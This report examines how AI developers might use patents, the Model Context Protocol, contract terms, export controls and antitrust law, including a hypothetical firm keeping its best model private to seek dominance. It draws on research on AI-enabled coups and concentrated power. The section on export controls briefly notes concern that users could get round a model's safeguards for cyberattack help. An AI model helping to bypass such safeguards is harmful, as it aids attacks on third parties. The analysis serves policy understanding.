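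Most of OpenAI's own patents protect features that a competitor could see and copy, such as the way an agent clicks through another program. One covers the automatic discount for customers who send the same text repeatedly. PatentVest found no patent on a model's design or pretraining method, although it lists six under training, scaling and safety. OpenAI keeps some of its methods secret, and nobody can now patent the others it published years ago.

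### Google's transformer patent

Google has patents on the design of AI models. It first applied to patent the transformer on 23 May 2017, about three weeks before its researchers published the design. The order mattered because many countries refuse to patent anything the inventor has already made public.

The central idea is self-attention, which lets a model relate each word to the words before it. Suppose a model has written "The glove shrank because it" and is processing "it". The model computes a list of numbers called a query for "it", and two more lists, a key and a value, for each word so far. Comparing the query with the keys might give "glove" a weight of 0.7, "shrank" 0.2 and the other words a total of 0.1. The model adds up the values in those proportions, so the new representation of "it" mostly reflects "glove".

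*Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) is the second American patent in the family. It claims a system that does this in a decoder, the part of a network that produces the output piece by piece. The broadest claim does not specify how to compare queries with keys or mention an encoder, the separate part of the original design that reads the input. A product infringes a claim only if it has every element listed, so a claim with few elements is harder to avoid.

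A rival could avoid the claim by replacing self-attention. State-space models such as Mamba, published in 2023, carry forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier words instead of comparing each new word with all of them. But the summary can lose details, so developers often add some self-attention layers, and Google could argue that those layers infringe.

A rival could also argue that the claim does not cover its model. Most chatbots today have only a decoder, which treats the question and the answer as one sequence. The claim requires the decoder to receive "a respective representation of each of the network inputs", and the patent describes an encoder that produces these representations. A court might therefore decide that the claim requires an encoder.

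Google has other patents for decoder-only models. *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Goodrich and colleagues, 2020) describes self-attention over a combined input and output. The website Patent Leaderboard lists at least four patents with that title, granted between January 2023 and May 2025.

The remaining defence is that the invention was not new. The examiner considered earlier papers on self-attention before granting the patent, so a challenger would probably need better evidence. The 2020 patent should last until May 2038 if no challenge succeeds and Google pays the fees.

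Google does not appear to have sued anyone over these patents, although its main rivals all use the transformer. One likely reason is that rivals such as Anthropic and OpenAI are also its customers, and both plan to rely partly on its chips. American courts have also found that Google illegally monopolised internet search and parts of online advertising, so trying to shut down other AI developers would attract regulators' attention.

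### Why large sellers avoid patent wars

Google would also risk a countersuit. Suppose one AI developer sells $20 billion of services a year and a smaller one sells $4 billion. Each owns patents that would entitle it to 1 per cent of the other's sales. If the larger developer sues, it can win $40 million a year, but the smaller one can sue back and win $200 million. The larger developer ends up $160 million a year worse off, before legal fees.

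A patent owner with no products faces no such risk. It can demand the same $200 million from the larger developer, which cannot use its own patents in reply because the owner sells nothing that could infringe them. The developer can still contest the owner's patents.

However, a patent owner without products usually cannot force a developer to stop using the patented technology. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court ended the practice of almost automatically ordering infringers to stop. Courts now consider, among other things, whether money would be adequate compensation, and it often is for an owner that has no sales to lose. These suits therefore raise AI developers' costs more than they keep developers out of the market, though a small developer would find it harder to pay.

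Large developers could use patents more safely against a start-up that has none of its own. A 1 per cent royalty on annual sales of $10 million would bring in only $100,000, so the main reason to sue would be to scare off the start-up's investors and customers. Van Dyk warned its investors of that danger when it challenged Xerox.

### Who is suing AI developers

In September 2026, Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI over five patents that cover ways of finding information, personalising results and generating content, according to Quinn (2026) in *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*.

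Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies, a Texas company, sued OpenAI and Anthropic in Delaware on 12 November. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* confirms the suit against Anthropic. Most of the other details come from Hetzscholdt's *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an analysis that ChatGPT wrote from the two complaints, so they should be treated with some caution. According to this analysis, Flinn is asserting five patents with a total of 1,080 claims, and alleges that the developers' models infringe them through attention, reasoning, memory and tool use.

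The two campaigns probably have a common origin. Patent Leaderboard's page *Naomi Felina Moneypenny* credits one of the inventors of Flinn's patents with 52 patents owned by the company Manyworlds.

Flinn's patent applications date back to 2015 and 2016, before Google's, but the five patents were issued only in 2025. American law lets an applicant keep an application pending and write new claims later, even after seeing what other companies sell, as long as the original description supports them. This can produce the kind of late patent Shapiro warned about. Flinn still has to show that its original description covers modern models, and the defendants can point to earlier research, including a 2014 paper that used attention for machine translation.

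*Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* (Robert, 2026) reports that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has filed two suits against Microsoft and one against Amazon since May 2026. The latest suit concerns Adams Bridge, an open-source hardware design for encryption that Microsoft uses in its data centres, so it has more to do with the equipment around AI than with the models. MIT sells no cloud services, so neither company can easily retaliate.

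Other cases show how varied the plaintiffs are. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s Copilot Targeted in Inventor’s AI Search Patent Suit* (2026) describes claims based on a search patent application from 2007. In October 2025 an individual, Haden Yonce, filed a patent case naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, according to GreyB's *Yonce v. Openai, LP*. PatSnap reports that the court permanently dismissed another suit against OpenAI after 119 days.

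Suits between competitors have been less common. One is between makers of legal AI tools. World IP Review's *Legal AI tools face off in a watershed patent battle* says it could set a precedent for software that drafts documents. Such companies have more reason to sue each other than Google and Microsoft do, because they sell similar products and often build them on models that anyone can rent. A patented feature may be one of the few things that set them apart.

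More patent suits are likely. Patent owners filed more suits of all kinds in 2025 than in any other year of the past decade, according to Law360's *New Patent Suits Surge As PTAB Challenges Get Tougher*. Lawyers attributed the rise to new policies at the US patent office that make patents harder to challenge there.

### Pledges not to sue

OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) in substance pledges to use the company's patents "only defensively", but with wide exceptions. The pledge lapses if the other party threatens or brings a claim against OpenAI, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

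That wording does not limit the exceptions to patent disputes. An author who sued OpenAI over copyright might lose the pledge's protection, and so might a rival that OpenAI accused of distilling its models. OpenAI also does not specify in the pledge how long it lasts or whether it would bind a company that bought the patents. A court might still hold OpenAI to the pledge if a developer had relied on it, but a start-up would be safer with a written licence.

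In 2013, Google made a narrower promise not to sue users, distributors or developers of open-source software over specified patents unless they attacked first. This gives more certainty about the listed patents but none about Google's other patents.

### Limits on AI patents

American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, and the Supreme Court held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that running such an idea on an ordinary computer is not enough to make it patentable. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, applied this rule to machine learning. Recentive had patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to choose which programmes television stations should show in each area. The court held the patents invalid because Recentive had not improved machine learning itself. It ruled that applying known methods to a new field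 was not enough, even if the software worked faster than people or kept learning from new data.

The decision threatens patents on uses of AI more than patents on better models. A developer that accuses a rival of copying an AI scheduling tool may lose quickly, whereas Google can argue that the transformer improved how the network works. The US patent office has also become more welcoming to AI patents. In 2025 a panel that included its director revived an application from Google's DeepMind on training a model for new tasks without losing its earlier skills, though courts do not have to follow the panel.

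Even a valid patent is hard to enforce against a method that a rival uses inside its own data centre. A customer can see that an agent clicks buttons but not how the developer trained it. Patenting a training method would therefore reveal it to competitors, who could use it with little risk of discovery. This helps explain why OpenAI mostly patents visible features. Developers that publish their models' weights are easier to sue, because a patent owner can download the model and study its design.

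An American patent also needs a human inventor, as the Federal Circuit confirmed in 2022 when it rejected the computer scientist Stephen Thaler's attempt to name an AI system as one. In November 2025 the patent office withdrew its earlier guidance on inventions made with AI. According to Golan, Cowles and Chaclas (2026), in *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights*, the office now treats generative AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A researcher who forms a definite idea of the invention can patent it even if AI helped a lot. If the AI worked out the whole invention and the researcher only recognised its value, the patent could be invalid.

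This rule could matter more as developers hand more of their research to AI. A defendant in a patent suit could demand the inventors' conversations with a model and argue that no person had the idea. Golan and colleagues also warn that describing an invention to a consumer AI service might count as making it public, and the inventor could lose the patent as a result.

### The Model Context Protocol

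An AI developer could also try to exclude rivals by controlling how models connect to other software. AI agents, which carry out tasks with other programs, need access to calendars, databases and company files. If ten AI applications each needed a separate connector for 200 such tools, programmers would have to write 2,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, they would need only one for each application and one for each tool, or 210 in total.

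Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. The owner of a tool, such as accounting software, runs a small program called a server. The server lists the tool's actions, such as "find an invoice", and the information each one needs. The AI application gives this list to the model. When the model chooses an action, the application sends the request to the server in the agreed format and returns the result to the model. The same server can work with Claude, ChatGPT or an open-weight model.

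OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google said the next month that it would support the protocol. In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation's board controls the budget and decides which projects to accept, while MCP's own maintainers make the technical decisions. Anthropic employees were among the lead maintainers at the time of the donation, so the company kept a good deal of influence over the protocol.

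Anthropic said it wanted MCP to remain open and independent of any one company. It also had commercial reasons to give up sole control. OpenAI and Google would have been reluctant to depend for long on an interface that a competitor could change, as IBM had changed its disk connections. They were large enough to create their own, as Compaq and its allies did when IBM introduced Micro Channel. Anthropic earns money from people using Claude, and new MCP servers make Claude more useful. Google gave its own protocol for communication between agents to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, probably for similar reasons.

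The protocol's licence also offers some protection against patents. The project has been moving from the MIT licence, which does not mention patents, to Apache 2.0. Under Apache 2.0, contributors license any of their patents that their contributions would infringe. A user who brings a patent suit over the software loses that patent licence. This protects users better than OpenAI's pledge, because the terms are specific and other harmful conduct does not end the licence.

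A developer that publishes an open protocol does not have to open anything else. MCP gives nobody a right to use a model, so Anthropic could still cut off Windsurf and OpenAI from Claude. In January 2026 Anthropic also stopped outside coding tools from running on its flat-rate Claude subscriptions. Users of those tools had to pay for each use, which could cost much more, or switch to a tool that the subscription covered, such as Anthropic's own.

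Developers also control their own applications. OpenAI builds ChatGPT's apps on MCP but reviews them before listing them in its directory. A tool that OpenAI rejects or ranks low may reach few ChatGPT users, even if its server works. MCP also does not require developers to let users move their past conversations, or the information saved about them, to a competing service. A customer with years of such records could find it hard to leave, much like a mill with a large library of glove patterns.

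The companies that own the tools and data can refuse access too. In 2025 Slack, the workplace messaging service, restricted how outside companies could copy and store its customers' messages, which made it harder for those companies to offer AI search across a customer's files. That November Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its browser agent from shopping through customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon gave security reasons, but it also has a commercial reason to keep other agents out, because it has its own AI shopping assistant.

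## How an AI firm could use these tools to seek lasting dominance

No AI developer today controls its market as Xerox controlled plain-paper copiers in the 1960s. But AI developers' product can do research, an advantage the older companies lacked. Suppose a frontier developer called Cedar trains a model well ahead of any on sale. Cedar doesn't sell the model, but uses it to design the next one and to invent drugs, batteries and machine parts, which Cedar patents. It sells weaker models to other companies, whose AI agents come to rely on an interface that Cedar controls. Its terms forbid these customers from building competing models.

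The idea of a private model comes from published work on AI and concentrated power. Developers already use contract terms that bar rivals, and some control the applications through which agents work. The plan to patent a model's inventions across many industries and the combination of these methods are both inferences from the historical cases.

### Keeping the best model in-house

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could use AI to seize political power. One danger they discuss is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Their summary argues that once AI is better than human experts at AI research, the leading project could improve its algorithms much faster than its rivals. Its executives could then reserve the best systems for themselves, citing security or productivity. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on models that companies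 use internally, warns that outsiders might not notice the gains, because they could come almost entirely from software.

These authors worry mostly about political power and safety, but a company could pursue commercial dominance in the same way. This would require the model to be worth more in Cedar's own laboratories than customers would pay for it, and Cedar to improve faster than its rivals can catch up.

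In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI researchers disagreed about whether companies will hold such models back. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. At that rate, Cedar would do better to keep the computing power than to sell it to customers for $200,000. Another participant expected companies to withhold some models partly because selling access exposes them to distillation. Those who expected public release pointed to companies' need for revenue and funding, and to competitive pressure.

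The need for revenue is a serious obstacle. Research worth $1 million does not pay for chips or electricity until it leads to something Cedar can sell. Meanwhile, a competitor that releases a slightly weaker model earns money it can spend on more chips. Holding a model back for a few months therefore looks much easier than holding it back for years.

A developer can also limit access to a model to a few chosen partners. Anthropic did this with Mythos, which it offered to companies including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase to help them defend their systems. The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* calls this privileged access.

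Developers use stronger models than they sell. In September 2026, OpenAI used an internal model to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The company described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its flagship at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). However, OpenAI announced the result rather than keeping it secret. A gap between a company's internal and public models also does not show that it is pulling away from its rivals, since they may have unreleased models too.

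The closest precedent is BASF's refusal to license its ammonia process after the First World War. The refusal became much less effective once inventors in France and Italy had their own processes.

### How long a secret could last

Cedar would have to protect the methods behind the model as well as the model. Suppose 100 people know a method, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it in any year. The chance that nobody leaks it in a year is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. If only five people know, the chance is 0.98^5, or about 90 per cent. Over three years, the chance of keeping the secret is about 74 per cent with five people and 0.2 per cent with 100.

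If AI models did most of the research, fewer people would need to know how it worked, so Cedar might keep a secret longer than companies that depended on large research staffs.

The calculation does not account for secrets that leak together, which can happen when a whole team leaves for a competitor, as a dozen IBM disk engineers did in 1967, or when a hacker copies everything at once. It also does not account for incomplete leaks, after which the competitor may still need years of experiments, as Du Pont did with indigo.

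Most importantly, the calculation leaves out independent discovery. Suppose Cedar's rivals have a 50 per cent chance each year of independently finding an equally good method. If five people know the secret, the probability that Cedar's advantage survives the year is about 45 per cent (0.90 × 0.50), and it would be only 50 per cent even if nobody leaked it.

A recent result in mathematics illustrates how publication helps rivals. In October 2026, OpenAI published a faster way to multiply matrices, the tables of numbers used in much of an AI model's arithmetic (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). For two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices, the method needs about *n*^2.25 operations, compared with about *n*^2.37 for the best earlier one. Outside researchers re-proved the result within weeks.

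Because OpenAI had published the method, those researchers knew what to prove and could consult OpenAI's argument. If OpenAI had hidden the method, they would not have known that it existed and might have needed many more years to find it, since decades of work had brought the exponent down only to about 2.37. A competitor with an equally capable model might have needed much less time, but this example doesn't show how much less.

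The example is also weak evidence of commercial value. The exponent describes what happens as the tables grow without limit, and a method with a lower exponent can still be slower at the sizes that real chips handle. If a hidden method did make Cedar's models much cheaper to run, rivals might suspect its existence from Cedar's prices.

### Patenting what the model invents

Patents, unlike trade secrets, could protect Cedar against independent discovery and turn a short lead into a long one. Suppose rivals take six months to match Cedar's private model, and Cedar files 1,000 sound patent applications a month during that time. It would hold rights lasting up to 20 years over 6,000 inventions that others might soon have made. If each patent cost $50,000 in legal work and fees, the total would be $300 million, which a large developer could afford.

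The nearest precedent is the German dye makers, who owned most American patents in their field but manufactured very little in the United States. To repeat this, Cedar would need its model to produce inventions that work outside a computer, and the current inventorship rule would require a person to conceive each one.

The most famous AI results so far don't meet the first condition because they are mathematical proofs, which are too abstract to patent. Cedar could patent a new drug or battery material, but rivals could go to court to challenge patents that claim a long list of untested guesses. Laboratory tests would strengthen the patents but slow Cedar down.

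Patenting an invention also makes it public. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing, and Cedar's rivals could then use their own models to design around the invention.

Many of the patents might also become invalid. An inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to a skilled person in the field. If most engineers work with capable models, courts may decide that many more inventions are obvious, though they have not settled how far AI should change this standard for obviousness. Rivals could also use their models to write and publish thousands of designs, which would stop Cedar from claiming those designs as new.

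Even valid patents might bring Cedar more money than control. A company that makes no drugs or batteries usually cannot get a court order that stops others from making them. To keep rivals out, Cedar would have to build factories or give one manufacturer an exclusive licence. Governments can also use patented inventions without the owner's consent, as the US Navy did in radio.

Cedar would meanwhile be competing with its own customers. Questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research overshadowed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Axios identified a wider doubt about whether researchers can safely use a frontier developer's tools for unpublished work. A drug company would have good reason not to share its best ideas with a supplier that was patenting drugs.

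### Controlling how agents connect

To exclude rivals through an interface, Cedar would need to control a connection that other companies' agents have to use. IBM had such control over disk makers, who had to follow every change it made to its processors. The main protocol for connecting AI models to tools is now open, so Cedar would need to control something else, such as an operating system, an app directory or customers' stored records.

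Google is better placed here than OpenAI or Anthropic because it owns Android, and an agent that books a taxi or answers a message may need access to the phone's functions. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open Android to rival AI companies, according to ABC News' *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). The News International's *Google ordered to open search data to AI rivals under EU rules* (2026) reports that the order covers 11 features of the operating system.

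The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) bars Google from requiring phone makers to carry its AI products as a condition of licensing its app store. It also limits agreements in which Google pays for such placement to one year. Rivals therefore get regular chances to bid, although Google can still outbid them.

These orders apply only to Google. Another developer could build similar control before any regulator acted. Its large customers might resist sooner, as Compaq and its allies did when IBM introduced Micro Channel.

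### Forbidding customers to build rivals

Terms that ban competing models would keep rivals out only if Cedar could detect violations and customers had no comparable supplier. Marconi's contracts worked for a time because shipowners had few alternatives. A company that objects to Cedar's terms can use another frontier developer's model, or an open-weight model that is some months behind.

American law would also give Cedar less freedom as it grew, because a ban that a small developer could use might be illegal for a dominant one. The Clayton Act, which ended IBM's tie between machines and cards, covers goods but not services, and access to a model over the internet is probably a service. A challenger would therefore more likely rely on the Sherman Act, and would have to show that Cedar had, or was close to having, monopoly power.

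The ban would also conflict with the rest of Cedar's plan, because each industry Cedar enters turns more of its customers into competitors. If it began selling drugs, a clause against "competing products" could cover every pharmaceutical company that used its models. Cedar would have to narrow the clause or lose those customers, along with the revenue that pays for its chips.

### AI that helps entrants

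Rivals could use AI to overcome the same barriers. The disk maker in the IBM example lost most of its profit when IBM changed a connection, because the redesign took a year and cost $600,000. If a model had cut that to one month and $60,000, the disk maker would have lost 500 rentals for a month instead of a year, reducing that loss from $900,000 to $75,000. Its total profit would have been about $1.67 million instead of $300,000, and IBM would have gained very little by changing the connection.

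Software connections should be the easiest to copy this way. One AI model could study how a program behaves and write a description, and another could write a compatible program from it, like the two teams in a clean room. But the second model may have read the original code during its training, like a programmer who had already read IBM's published manual. The code's owner could then argue that the new program was not written independently. Contracts can also limit how a rival may study a program, which is how IBM beat LzLabs.

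AI could also search for ways around patents by reading each claim and proposing designs that leave out one of its elements. This would save less time for physical products. Canon took eight years to develop its first plain-paper copier, and much of that work was building and testing machines.

Cedar could use the same tools to change its interfaces more often and to draft patents that cover likely workarounds. If its private model were much better than anything its rivals could use, Cedar would probably gain more from AI than they would. If the models were similarly capable, AI would probably help the entrants more, since Cedar would have to block every way of copying an interface or avoiding a claim, and an entrant would need to find only one.

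### Foreign rivals and the export-control order

Cedar's rights would also be weaker abroad, where a government that wanted its own AI industry might be slow to enforce an American company's contracts or trade secrets. In a crisis, it could also seize Cedar's patents, as the United States did with the German chemical patents.

Cedar's own government could restrict it much faster than a court could. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access them. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill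 Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

The government worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards to get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that no review was necessary. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

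Such an order could apply even to a model that is kept private. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits a model's weights better than remote use of the model, because it is unclear whether answering a foreign customer's question counts as an export. A control on the weights alone would barely affect ordinary customers, but it could shut foreign researchers out of Cedar's own laboratory.

However, a government can also use its power to favour a company. The June order applied only to Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plan to restrict competing models with similar skills. Officials who relied on Cedar for defence work might protect it from competition, much as the Defense Department helped Bell in the 1950s. Foreign customers also learned in June that they could lose an American supplier overnight, which gives them a reason to support suppliers elsewhere.

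### Antitrust cases at the speed of AI

Antitrust cases move far more slowly. The government's case against Xerox took about two and a half years because Xerox settled. The second Bell case took seven years to settle, and the government dropped its last IBM case after thirteen years.

The Google search case is the best recent comparison. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly through exclusive distribution agreements. He entered the final judgment in December 2025, more than five years after the complaint. If the computing power needed for a given AI capability fell sixfold each year for five years, it would drop by a factor of almost 7,800. Nobody knows whether that rate will last, but a remedy designed around the products in the original complaint could easily be out of date.

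Mehta wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that generative AI had become "a formidable nascent threat" to search engines between the two phases of the case. He therefore extended the remedies to AI products that answer questions on a wide range of subjects, and named OpenAI among the companies likely to qualify for help.

Google has to share two kinds of data with qualified competitors at marginal cost. The first is information about its web index, such as each page's address, when Google last visited it and how likely it is to be spam. The second is user data that Google has fed into two of its ranking systems. Mehta reasoned that the exclusive agreements had let Google see far more searches than its rivals, which improved its results and attracted still more users. Sharing the data would reduce some of that advantage.

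Competitors can also get search results from Google under five-year licences while they improve their own. In the first year they may use Google's results for at most 40 per cent of their American searches, and the limit then falls. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop all payments for distribution. The law firm Hughes Hubbard notes in *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case* that Mehta saw rapid change in AI as a reason against a break-up. The speed of AI can therefore make courts more cautious, and it can also make their orders late.

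The government and Google both appealed. The government wants to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the appeals court to reverse the monopoly finding, and argues that it competed on merit (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

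In May, Mehta had declined to suspend the data-sharing order during the appeal, because the sharing was still months away and he could not yet judge the harm to Google. He left Google free to ask again (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026).

The European Commission acted faster, issuing its own search-data order on 16 July 2026, six months after opening formal proceedings. The Digital Markets Act sets duties in advance for certain large platforms, so the Commission did not first have to prove that Google had abused a monopoly. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that search engines and AI chatbots will get daily records for five years at cost-based prices.

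Google challenged the order in court in September and asked for its suspension, citing users' privacy (The News International, *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*, 2026). Licensing is due to start in January 2027. The search company DuckDuckGo complains that licensees must pass external audits while nobody outside Google checks the cost figures Google reports (Rijo, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, 2026).

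A slow case can still influence a company before it ends. The suit against Bell probably encouraged it to license the transistor, and IBM began charging separately for software five months after the government sued. But Cedar might worry less about a break-up than those companies did. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, American agencies have recently tried three times to break up large technology companies and failed each time.

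### Could a court order a developer to license its weights?

The Justice Department came close to asking for this in the Google case. In October 2024 it proposed that Google make available the models it used for search, either whole or through a connection to Google's computers, according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ, State AGs File Proposed Remedial Framework in Google Search Antitrust Case* (2024). Under the final judgment's section on user data, however, Google need not disclose trade secrets such as algorithms, ranking signals or "post-trained LLMs" (language models that have been through the later stages of training).

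That wording limits one remedy in one case, so another court could still order a licence, but it would need a reason tied to illegal conduct. Mehta wrote that a remedy needs a factual basis and should take away what the company gained by breaking the law. If Cedar had bought up rivals or used exclusive contracts to get the data behind its model, the government could argue that the weights were partly a product of that conduct. The argument would probably fail if Cedar had only kept good methods secret.

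A settlement could go further, as in 1958, when RCA agreed to provide technical information along with its patents. Congress could also pass a law, though the developer might then demand compensation.

A licence for model weights would be harder to control than one for patents. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. A court could limit the licence to approved companies, as Judge Mehta did with Google's data. His conditions include security standards, yearly recertification and a check for risks to national security. One careless licensee could still leak the weights. A foreign licensee might also need an export licence.

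A competitor with the weights and enough chips could immediately run the model, adapt it to particular tasks and study how it behaves, whereas many American licensees of the German drug patents could not make the product at all. But the competitor could not learn from the weights how Cedar chose its training data, which experiments failed or how to build the next model.

Delay would also reduce their value. Suppose that, because of a court case, competitors receive a model two years after Cedar finishes it. At the sixfold yearly rate, a model that cost $360 million to train would by then cost about $10 million to match ($360 million ÷ 6²), so competitors would hardly need the licence. To help them, the order would have to cover each new model soon after Cedar trained it, and probably some of the know-how too.

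Competitors with free model weights would also need chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains and industrial policy, finds that concentration increases further up the supply chain, from models to the inputs needed to make them. It also cites Korinek and Vipra (2025), who found that economies of scale in computing power, data and talent push the market for large models towards a few firms. Without chips, a competitor with free weights would be as unable to compete as the telephone makers who had free Bell patents but could not sell to Bell's operating companies.

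A court could more easily supervise an order requiring Cedar to sell access to its model on equal terms, without the ban on building rivals. Competitors could learn from the model's answers while the weights stayed on Cedar's computers, and the court could end the arrangement if it went wrong. Google's search licences work similarly. Courts would still hesitate to set prices and service terms for a product that changes every few months, a worry the Supreme Court raised in *Trinko*.

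Such an order would do little about a model that Cedar never sells, unless it also covered internal models. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their frontier systems with several stakeholders, which would reduce the advantage of keeping one private. To enforce such sharing, a regulator would have to know which models a developer had kept private, and outsiders still rely largely on developers to tell them.
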